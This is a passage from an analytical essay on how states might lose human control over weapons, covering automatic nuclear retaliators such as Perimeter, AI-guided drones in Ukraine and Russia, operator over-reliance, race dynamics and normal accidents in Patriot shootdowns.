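A machine may also fire when nobody has attacked. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack without the machine is 2%. The state would not retaliate and would lose 100, so its expected loss is 2 a year. Now suppose the machine reduces the chance of attack to zero but sometimes fires by mistake, starting a war in which the state loses 110. If *q* is the yearly chance of a false firing, the machine lowers the state's expected loss only if 110*q* is less than 2, which means *q* must be below about 1.8%.

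A machine with a false-firing rate of 1% a year passes this test comfortably, but over thirty years it has about a 26% chance of starting at least one war by mistake. Without the machine, the chance of at least one attack over the same period is about 45%. On these numbers, a government might choose to build the machine but would hardly feel safe with it.

Schelling illustrated the same problem with a watchdog that sometimes bites innocent passers-by. His model assumes that the enemy is certain to act unless threatened, which makes accidents easier to tolerate. On that assumption, the machine in the example would be worth building even with a 90% chance of a false firing. The limit in the example is only 1.8% because an attack was already unlikely. Such a machine therefore makes most sense to a state that expects an attack soon, and least sense to one in a long and fairly stable peace.

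To reduce the risk of accidents, he proposed making the threat as small as possible while keeping it effective. If the machine fired on only one alarm in ten, chosen at random, an attacker would still expect to lose 1 on average. False alarms would start a war only one time in ten, so the owner could tolerate about 18 of them a century instead of about two. But an attacker who stood to gain 12 instead of 10 would again find the attack worthwhile.

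The limit on false firings is also tighter if deterrence sometimes fails. If the machine only halved the chance of attack, from 2% to 1%, its owner would lose 110 in each remaining attack because the machine would retaliate. The chance of a false firing would then have to stay below about 0.8% a year.

### What the numbers leave out

Engineers could not show that a real machine met any of these limits. It would have to run for about 165 years without a false firing before they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1.8% a year. Simulated attacks would help, but the engineers would choose them, and the dangerous false alarm is likely to be one that nobody thought of. Danilevich said that Soviet early-warning sensors had mistaken flocks of geese for an attack.

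The enemy must also know that the machine exists and believe that it works. Schelling pointed out that proving a commitment may mean showing the enemy how to defeat it. The enemy may suspect the owner of having secretly switched the machine off if that is possible, but an owner that really cannot switch it off cannot correct a mistake.

The example includes only one machine and one kind of attack. If the attacker also builds a machine, a false firing by either one sets off the other, so each state has to worry about the quality of its rival's engineering. A real machine would also need rules for a single warhead launched by accident, a strike by a third country, and an attack on an ally. An enemy could infer from the chosen threshold how much it could do without being punished.

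Finally, the victim's figure of −110 covers only its own losses, not the deaths the machine causes in the other country and in countries downwind. A government that gave those deaths any weight would demand a much lower rate of false firings.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research organisation RAND, imagined the most extreme machine of this kind in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that the United States could spend about $10 billion to build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and link it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off.

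According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn later founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is as frightening and inexorable as a weapon can be, and Kahn said it seemed "ideal" for deterring a direct attack, setting aside coding errors. But he rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable" in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a magazine's reprint of passages from the book (Kahn, 2014). Deterrence might fail even if the machine made failure very unlikely, and the machine would then kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically".

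Kahn's idea of control included limiting the harm a weapon could do, as well as being able to switch it off. He considered a version that had no computer and that leaders could reliably control. He still thought it was not controllable enough, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals power over every life on Earth. In the earlier example, if the harm to the owner from a false firing were 10,000 instead of 110, the rate of false firings would have to stay below 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000 years.

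Kahn also described a variant for lesser provocations, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. He expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

Kahn had worried that talking about the idea might lead "some colonel" to draw up a formal requirement for such a machine. To his surprise, everyone he spoke to found it unacceptable. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than buy one. This is good evidence for the Dutch claim, since these people planned for nuclear war and were not squeamish.

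But Kahn's main explanation for their refusal, apart from morality and politics, was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers with a great deal to lose. That explanation does not apply to a regime that expects to fall anyway. Kahn also thought people might accept a milder version, the Homicide Pact Machine, under which the two countries would automatically destroy each other if deterrence failed. He observed that policy-makers preferred being killed by the other side's weapons to being killed by their own.

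### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union built the closest publicly known thing to an automatic retaliator, formally named Perimeter but called the Dead Hand by many. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, traces it to a fear of "decapitation" among Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards. They feared that American missiles might kill them within minutes, before they could order a reply.

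Blair (1993) describes how the system would have worked:

1. The general staff sent a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. This activated a radio station, which could from then on operate by itself under nuclear attack.
2. Electronic devices at the station watched for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If they detected both, the apparatus put together a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and sent it through a buried low-frequency antenna to special complexes up to 600 miles away.
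4. Those complexes held emergency communications rockets, which would pass the order on to the nuclear forces.

In Blair's account, a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was automatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) gives the crew a larger role, with three officers deep in a bunker who were to launch the command rockets themselves. The best-known account, Thompson's magazine article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on perfecting the system. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Thompson's article, writes that one man with a launch button had the final authority.

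The accounts disagree about how many people were involved and how much they decided. A crew that only turns keys when the lights come on has little control, while officers with the authority to launch could at least refuse. But those officers would be sealed in a bunker, unable to ask anyone what had happened, and would know only that the ground had shaken and that they had lost contact with Moscow.

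A senior official also had to switch the system on. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a blog post by Isegoria, quotes Thompson's article as saying that Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a crisis, when it began to monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. This arrangement greatly reduces the risk of accidents. If the system in the earlier example ran for only one month a year, and the whole risk of attack fell in that month, its owner could tolerate a false-firing rate twelve times as high while it was on. The real advantage would be smaller, because a crisis is also when tired and frightened people are most likely to misread a signal.

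### A deterrent that nobody announced

Perimeter fits Schelling's theory badly because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a commitment cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls the scene in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* in which the title character tells the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless "if you keep it a secret".

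WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article by Thompson in which Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, gave a different reason for building the system. They said it was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves, or, in Zheleznyakov's words, to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who sees signs of an incoming attack and fears he will be dead in ten minutes is under pressure to launch at once. If he knows that somebody can retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

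If this is right, the Soviet Union automated part of the decision to retaliate after its leaders' deaths so that, while alive, they would have more time to decide whether to launch in response to a radar signal. This reduced human control over retaliation but increased it over the launch decision, which was far more likely to arise, so the system may have made an accidental war less likely overall. But both men had reason to describe the system favorably, and Yarynich told Thompson that it was "very, very nice".

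### The fully automatic version

The evidence that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a fully automatic machine comes mainly from three interviews John Hines conducted in Moscow in 1992 and 1993.

Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command missiles if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for military industry, approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Akhromeev evidently made the decision after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

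Danilevich also said that the military had rejected the idea because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Earlier in the conversation, he had seemed to describe a missile that launched by itself after a massive strike. But when Hines asked about the comparable American system, in which a person had to push a button, Danilevich agreed that the automatic part was the transmission of the signal.

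Korobushin contradicts them both. Hines and colleagues record him saying in December 1992 that a system already in place would automatically launch all the remaining missiles, without anyone needing to push a button, even if every leader and command centre had gone. He added that it was switched off and was for use only in a crisis. Yet according to Surikov, Korobushin was the officer who had persuaded Akhromeev to stop the automatic system.

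Surikov is probably more reliable on this point. A designer has little to gain from saying that his superiors rejected his work, and Danilevich supports him. Korobushin may have been exaggerating, since he was telling an American that American plans for limited nuclear strikes would have been "futile", or he may have been speaking loosely about a system that still had a crew. Only the record of Danilevich's interview comes from a tape; the other two come from notes. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* identifies BDM, a Pentagon contractor, as the study's producer, so the witnesses were speaking to a former enemy soon after losing the Cold War. The website Russian Defense Policy reports that commentators still disagree about whether the sensors ever became part of Perimeter.

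If Surikov was right, the Soviet designers and a powerful party official wanted a nuclear trigger that worked without any human being, but the chief of staff stopped it because he, or at least his adviser, was afraid of an accident. The state's decision depended on a few men, and a different chief of staff might have said yes.

The version with a crew is also dangerous. RAND counts a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand system as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear conflict, along with a false alarm in an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

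### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear strategy, proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider a system of its own. They argued that the American command system dated from a period when missiles had to fly from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the president time to respond. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military uses of artificial intelligence were shrinking that time. They warned that the president might soon be unable to make a considered decision and transmit the orders before the warheads arrived.

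This argument is about speed, whereas Schelling's is about a victim who has time to retaliate but would rather not. The Soviet planners feared that nobody would be left alive to give the order, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that a living president would be too slow. An automatic system would address all three problems, but a state can solve the last two in other ways. Danilevich said his side had come to prefer a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that was practically impossible for an enemy to destroy. He thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage, so nobody would need to decide in minutes.

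A protected reserve needs somebody alive to command it and a way to send the order. To send the order, the United States had its Emergency Rocket Communications System, in which a missile carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes Perimeter as very similar, but stresses that people still had to actively decide to use the American rockets.

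O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied to the proposal within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported the proposal under a headline about experts who wanted AI to control nuclear weapons. The proposal's weakness is that less warning time also leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. A president who has six minutes and uses them badly may start a war by mistake, but a machine that needs only six seconds removes the chance that somebody will notice that the warning was set off by, for example, a flock of geese.

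### Pledges to keep people in charge

Since then, governments have moved in the opposite direction, at least in public. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar statement to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

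None of these statements is a treaty, so in 2026 they have only as much force as current governments choose to give them. Biden left office in January 2025, and his successors can replace a posture review without breaking an agreement. The pledges are also hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a system advises an officer or acts alone may depend on software that no government will show to a rival.

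The pledges are somewhat more informative than an ordinary expression of good intentions because, in Schelling's terms, governments give something up by making them. A state can deter an enemy with an automatic machine only if the enemy believes that no person will intervene. By announcing that a person will always decide whether to retaliate, these governments have given up whatever they might have gained by claiming otherwise.

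## Do jamming, speed and rivalry push armed forces to give up control?

A government can promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons without giving up anything its forces use from day to day. Human control is harder to keep for drone crews in Ukraine, because the enemy jams the radio links they use to control their weapons. An officer there might let software steer a drone over the last few hundred metres, and a year later let it look for the target as well. A colleague might then let interceptors launch automatically when radar detects an attack. Each change saves lives or drones, and neither officer ever decides to build a weapon beyond human control.

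### When the radio link fails

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. An ordinary drone that loses contact with its pilot "will crash uselessly into the countryside" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Hills and buildings also block drones' control signals, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukraine's own drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck driving at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres.

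The usual remedy is *target lock*. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone then tracks it through the camera and steers towards it, even if the link breaks. This isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, so there is little time for the situation to change.

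According to CSIS's interviewees, drones that can steer themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that depend on the pilot throughout. These figures are estimates from people in the industry, some of whom sell the equipment, and not the results of a trial. But even if the true gain were half as large, few commanders would turn it down.

None of this requires the drone to choose its own target. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres, and a pilot can often lock on from a kilometre away, before the drone gets that close. If the target is a refinery, planners can pick it weeks in advance and load a route into the drone. A moving target that the pilot cannot see before the link fails, such as a supply truck far behind the front, is harder. The army then has to find a better link, leave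 the truck alone, or let software pick it out.

### How far Ukraine and Russia have gone

Target lock was rare until recently. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, but Breaking Defense reported that only 10,000 of them definitely used AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025. Drones that strike supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away and says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

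Russia has taken the same step with the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Every mass-produced version now has basic target lock. The operator picks the target, and the software tracks it as a moving patch that contrasts with the background, without identifying it. A Molniya therefore can't search for tanks, and it presumably can't tell if its lock slips from a tank to a bus.

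It is less clear how often either army lets drones choose their own targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that all the systems then on the battlefield largely kept a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. But an expert quoted the next month in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said AI was selecting and recognising targets "practically every time" Ukrainian units showed long-range strikes on Russian supplies. Another passage describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for the target itself. The two accounts may describe different drones, or the expert may have used "selection" loosely to mean tracking a target that a pilot had locked onto.

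| Step | What people still choose | What the army gains | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | The target and every movement | – | The norm until 2025 |
| Target lock | The individual target | Drones that get through jamming near the target | Common in both armies |
| Target search | The area and the kind of target | Drones that can hunt beyond the reach of their link | Reported for Russia's V2U; accounts of Ukraine differ |
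| Automatic launch | The sector, the trigger and when to switch it on | Faster reaction with fewer crews | A possible next step for Ukrainian interceptors |
| The machine sets the objective | Whether to build it and switch it on | Nothing that either army has named | No known case |

The step from target lock to target search matters most, because it makes the weapon autonomous in the ordinary sense. It may also be one of the easiest, since the camera and computer can stay the same. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, observed that full autonomy may come down to "merely flipping a software switch". The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it began with target lock and planned to add, in stages, bombs that release themselves, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and finally automatic take-off and landing. A soldier would then only launch the drone and mark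 a point on a map.

### The V2U

Russia may already have a drone that searches for its own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, a small winged drone that Russian forces were using around Sumy. The agency said the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). In April 2026 Bondar went further, judging that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and had kept developing it although it was killing or injuring civilians.

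Bondar cites Ukrainian examinations of Russia's intercepted V2U drones, which found no parts that would let an operator control them. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says an operator could also fly the drone manually through a Ukrainian mobile phone network. Russia may have built more than one version. Almost all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated the claims as unconfirmed. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that no one had yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack in one weapon.

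Choosing targets is hardest where such a drone would be most useful. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that a machine can learn to recognise howitzers and armoured vehicles because they look unlike anything else nearby. But both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. If the software attacks vans, it will sooner or later attack a family, but if it ignores them it will miss many supply runs.

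If Bondar is right, Russia has knowingly used a weapon, the V2U, that picks its own targets and that nobody can stop. She calls it fully autonomous, but it falls well short of what the two Dutch bodies meant by that term, because Russian soldiers still decide where and when to send it and it has no part in setting the aims of the war.

### Faster than a person can react

Speed can remove a person from the decision even when the communications link works. A rocket flying at 500 metres a second will land ten seconds after a radar detects it 5 km away. If the defence needs three seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needs five to reach the rocket, the operator has two seconds to understand the situation and press a button, so any army that wants to stop such rockets has to let the machine fire.

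Ukraine's air defence has a different problem, which is keeping enough trained crews awake in the right places to chase each Shahed. This Iranian-designed attack drone, which Russia launches in large numbers, is propeller-driven and slow compared with a missile. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on drones of this type between November 2025 and June 2026, and with more autonomy they could launch automatically when a radar detects an attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says existing technology can automate up to 95% of the interception cycle, according to 24tv.ua's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*.

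According to the ministry, a person still designates the target. The remaining 5% therefore includes the most important decision in the cycle, which makes the percentage less alarming than it sounds. Automatic launch would take that decision away from the person. A supervisor could still choose which sector to defend, switch the system off while friendly aircraft pass, restrict it to objects of a certain size and speed, and shut it down after a bad shot, but would have no control over individual shots.

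Giving up that control is less dangerous against an attack drone than against most targets, because the drone has no crew on board. A wrong decision may still destroy one of Ukraine's own drones or endanger an aircraft, but it is much less likely to kill someone than a wrong decision about a van. This is a sensible reason to automate air defence first. It also makes success in air defence weak evidence about whether the same army should automate attacks on vehicles, although the same engineers and officers will bring their confidence to that work.

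### Approval by routine

A person who approves every attack may still have little influence. Ukraine wants each operator to handle more drones because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a proposed target properly, and each drone proposes one every ten minutes. Supervising 30 drones would take up all of the operator's time. With 60 drones, the operator would have only ten seconds for each proposal, but the army could still say that a human approves every strike.

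Accurate software can also give operators less reason to check its proposals. If 98% of the proposed targets are correct, 200 proposals will contain about four mistakes, and an operator who examines each one for 20 seconds will spend 67 minutes looking for them. An operator who approves every proposal immediately will be right as often as the software and lose fewer targets through delay. Superiors notice when a tank escapes, but they may never learn that a drone hit the wrong target, because the impact destroys its camera.

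Even a reasonable, hard-working operator tends to start approving proposals out of habit when the machine is nearly always right and the army rewards speed. Better software makes the habit stronger. At 99.8% accuracy, the operator sees about one mistake in 500 proposals and has probably stopped checking by then.

This does not always make the weapon more dangerous. In 200 proposed attacks, an alert operator who catches half the mistakes of the 98% software lets two wrong attacks through. An operator who catches none of the mistakes of the 99.8% software lets through an average of 0.4. The weapon becomes more dangerous when accuracy falls and nobody notices. For example, Euromaidan Press says a system trained on too little snow may make mistakes when the ground turns white. By then, an operator who has approved thousands of good proposals is poorly prepared to spot the first bad ones.

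An army could check whether its supervisors are really supervising by recording how often they refuse a proposal and how long they take, and by mixing in false proposals, as airports mix false images into those that baggage screeners see. A refusal rate close to zero for real proposals would be reassuring only if the supervisors also caught the false ones.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

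Rivalry makes all these steps harder to refuse. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision", but added that this restraint might not last if an authoritarian rival acted differently. According to Sauer, he conceded that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the problem. Danylo Tsvok, who heads an AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry opened in March 2026, told The Strategist that in modern warfare "the advantage goes to whoever makes decisions faster". According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, predicted that his country would have to win the race for full autonomy by 2027.

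*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race of this kind, though to build the first very powerful AI rather than drones. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

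If two teams know each other's skill and the stronger one leads by 0.3, the weaker team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below *s* − 0.3, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The weaker team's expected payoff is then about *s* − 0.3, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Staying behind is at least as good as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*, so a leader that is any safer gives its rival a reason to lower its safety and win. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that limit is a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

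| Lead in skill | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.3 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The race is most dangerous between close rivals who hate each other. More competitors can make it worse, because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, it also rises to 83% if skills range from 0 to 0.5, because corner-cutting then matters more than skill.

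Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, more surprisingly, that information can increase the danger. If two bitter rivals don't know either side's skill, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when they know both. A team that might be well ahead has something to lose by taking risks, but a team that knows its rival is just behind has to take them.

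### Where armies differ from the model

The assumptions of enmity and a small lead both fit Russia and Ukraine well. CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes much longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same pressure in AI development generally, where races push developers to release systems before testing them adequately.

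An army that fields a better drone in May has an advantage only until its enemy adapts, perhaps by June. Spending another month on testing would therefore lose it a month's advantage, which is unlikely to decide the war. But the race to build better drones never ends, so the temptation to cut testing short returns with every new version.

Another assumption in the model is that a disaster harms everyone equally. When a V2U kills Ukrainian civilians, Russia suffers almost none of the harm, so it has less reason to be careful than the model implies. Friendly fire gives an army more reason to be careful, because it harms only the army that neglected safety. We should therefore expect an army racing its enemy to take great care to protect its own soldiers and much less to protect people on the other side.

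Safety and speed can also be compatible in weapons. A drone that attacks a burnt-out wreck or a decoy is less safe and less useful, so even an army that only wants more hits will pay for better target recognition. The two goals conflict when the software cannot reliably identify a vehicle. A commander who wants to spare civilians will set it to let the vehicle go, while one who wants to stop supplies will set it to attack.

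Agreements between rivals could change the incentives, but each side would need to see how careful the other was being. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for software. An army can learn about its enemy's skill from captured drones, but it can learn much less about its enemy's restraint. In the model, knowing more about the enemy's skill only makes matters worse.

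### Cables, satellites and distrust

Armies put much effort into keeping the link to their drones, so jamming does not simply drive them towards autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the picture and the commands. Radio jammers cannot disrupt it. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, expected these drones to become more common. His unit had tried AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on rough ground, he told Euromaidan Press.

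Bondar notes that fibre-optic cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. That is one reason the Molniya uses target lock instead. Satellite links can also keep a person involved at long range. Ukraine's Hornet drone has a Starlink terminal that lets its operator choose targets, and Zhluktenko said target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. The drone is then out of human control for perhaps a few seconds.

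Many soldiers also distrust the software. AI-assisted drones tested at the front in Ukraine often overlooked targets that a good pilot would have spotted, an officer in the country's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press. One of UNN's experts warned that a drone sent 200 km by itself might develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. In Norway, Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily. Sauer had given one reason ten years earlier. He argued that armies had an incentive to keep humans as a fail-safe because autonomous weapons could kill their own side much faster than people could intervene.

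Some claims of autonomy turn out to be advertising. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted drone swarms from 2021 onwards, but Bondar found no sign that it had fielded one. She also doubts a report that a Lancet, a Russian munition, carried out a strike autonomously, because Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was steering it.

How long this restraint will last depends on its cause. If poor performance is the only objection, it will disappear as the software improves, which the officer who complained about missed targets called "just a matter of time". Fear of hitting one's own troops should last longer, since even a rare error is serious when thousands of drones are in the air, but it protects civilians far from the front only incidentally.

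### Is step-by-step acceptance a choice?

Armies that pay for fibre and satellite terminals evidently value control. On this evidence, the two Dutch bodies were right that these states do not want loss of control for its own sake. They accept it when the alternative is to lose the drone, the target or the crew.

The outcome is still not an accident, because a commander who orders target search knows that the drone, not a pilot, will pick the vehicle. If the drone then attacks a bus, the commander didn't intend that attack but accepted the risk of it. If the army keeps the same settings afterwards, it accepts that risk knowing more about it. By Bondar's account, Russia has reached this point with the V2U.

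When ten officers have each approved one step, it is harder to say who chose the result. The officer who approved target lock could not be expected to answer for automatic launch five years later. But governments can see all the steps together, even if their officers can't. CSIS found that Ukraine's military already has a long-term aim of as much autonomy as proves useful, with people still deciding whether to attack. A government with that aim intends every step short of handing over that decision. If it later hands over the decision too, under pressure from jamming or from Russia, that will also be its choice, even if each official involved remembers only approving an upgrade.

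## Can control be lost when no state chose to give it up?

An officer who lets a drone search for its own targets has made a decision, but people can also lose control without deciding to. The two Dutch bodies acknowledged this when they warned that weapons might grow too complex. A stronger argument is that states' decisions and intentions hardly matter, because mistakes, faults and unforeseen combinations of events can cause even a government determined to keep control to lose it.

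### Why accidents might be normal

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that states can lose control of their technologies without choosing to. Armed forces are adopting new, complex and opaque technologies that interact with one another. Danzig expected accidents, sabotage and effects that emerge only when systems interact. He predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

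Deterrence discourages attacks but doesn't prevent accidents. A technical lead doesn't help much, because rivals soon acquire the same technology and may spend less on making it safe. "Error is as important as malevolence," Danzig told Breaking Defense (2018), adding that the people who make these errors are often quite smart. He saw little and declining benefit in keeping humans in the loop, and wanted engineers to design in safeguards from the start.

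Danzig conceded that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, which makes his prediction hard to test. "A number of occasions" could mean a few minor accidents in fifty years or a catastrophe in the next five.

*Normal accident theory* offers a more definite mechanism. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He looked for two properties in a system. The first is complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, so engineers cannot test every combination of faults. The second is *tight coupling*, in which one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

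*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that the two properties also require opposite remedies. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because a small mishap can escalate quickly. Complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. An organisation cannot fully provide both, so on Perrow's theory it will eventually have an accident. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's own properties, though they may be rare.

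A long safe record in a complex, tightly coupled system would count against the theory. The US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines have such records, which some scholars credit to experienced crews and their habit of learning from failures. But a defender of the theory can always answer that the accident has not happened yet, so it is more useful to examine accidents that did happen. An accident supports the theory if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination of faults, but it needs another explanation if people knew about the flaw and could have fixed it.

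### The Tornado

Patriot's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War can be examined in this way. The system was mainly used in that war to intercept ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic "friend or foe" query and received no answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

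Several things had gone wrong at once, according to the inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004):

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen did not know.
- The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
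- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they believed a missile was heading for them, so waiting would have seemed reckless. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

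### Two batteries that agreed

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the military's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The batteries and the command centre grew more confident with each report, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

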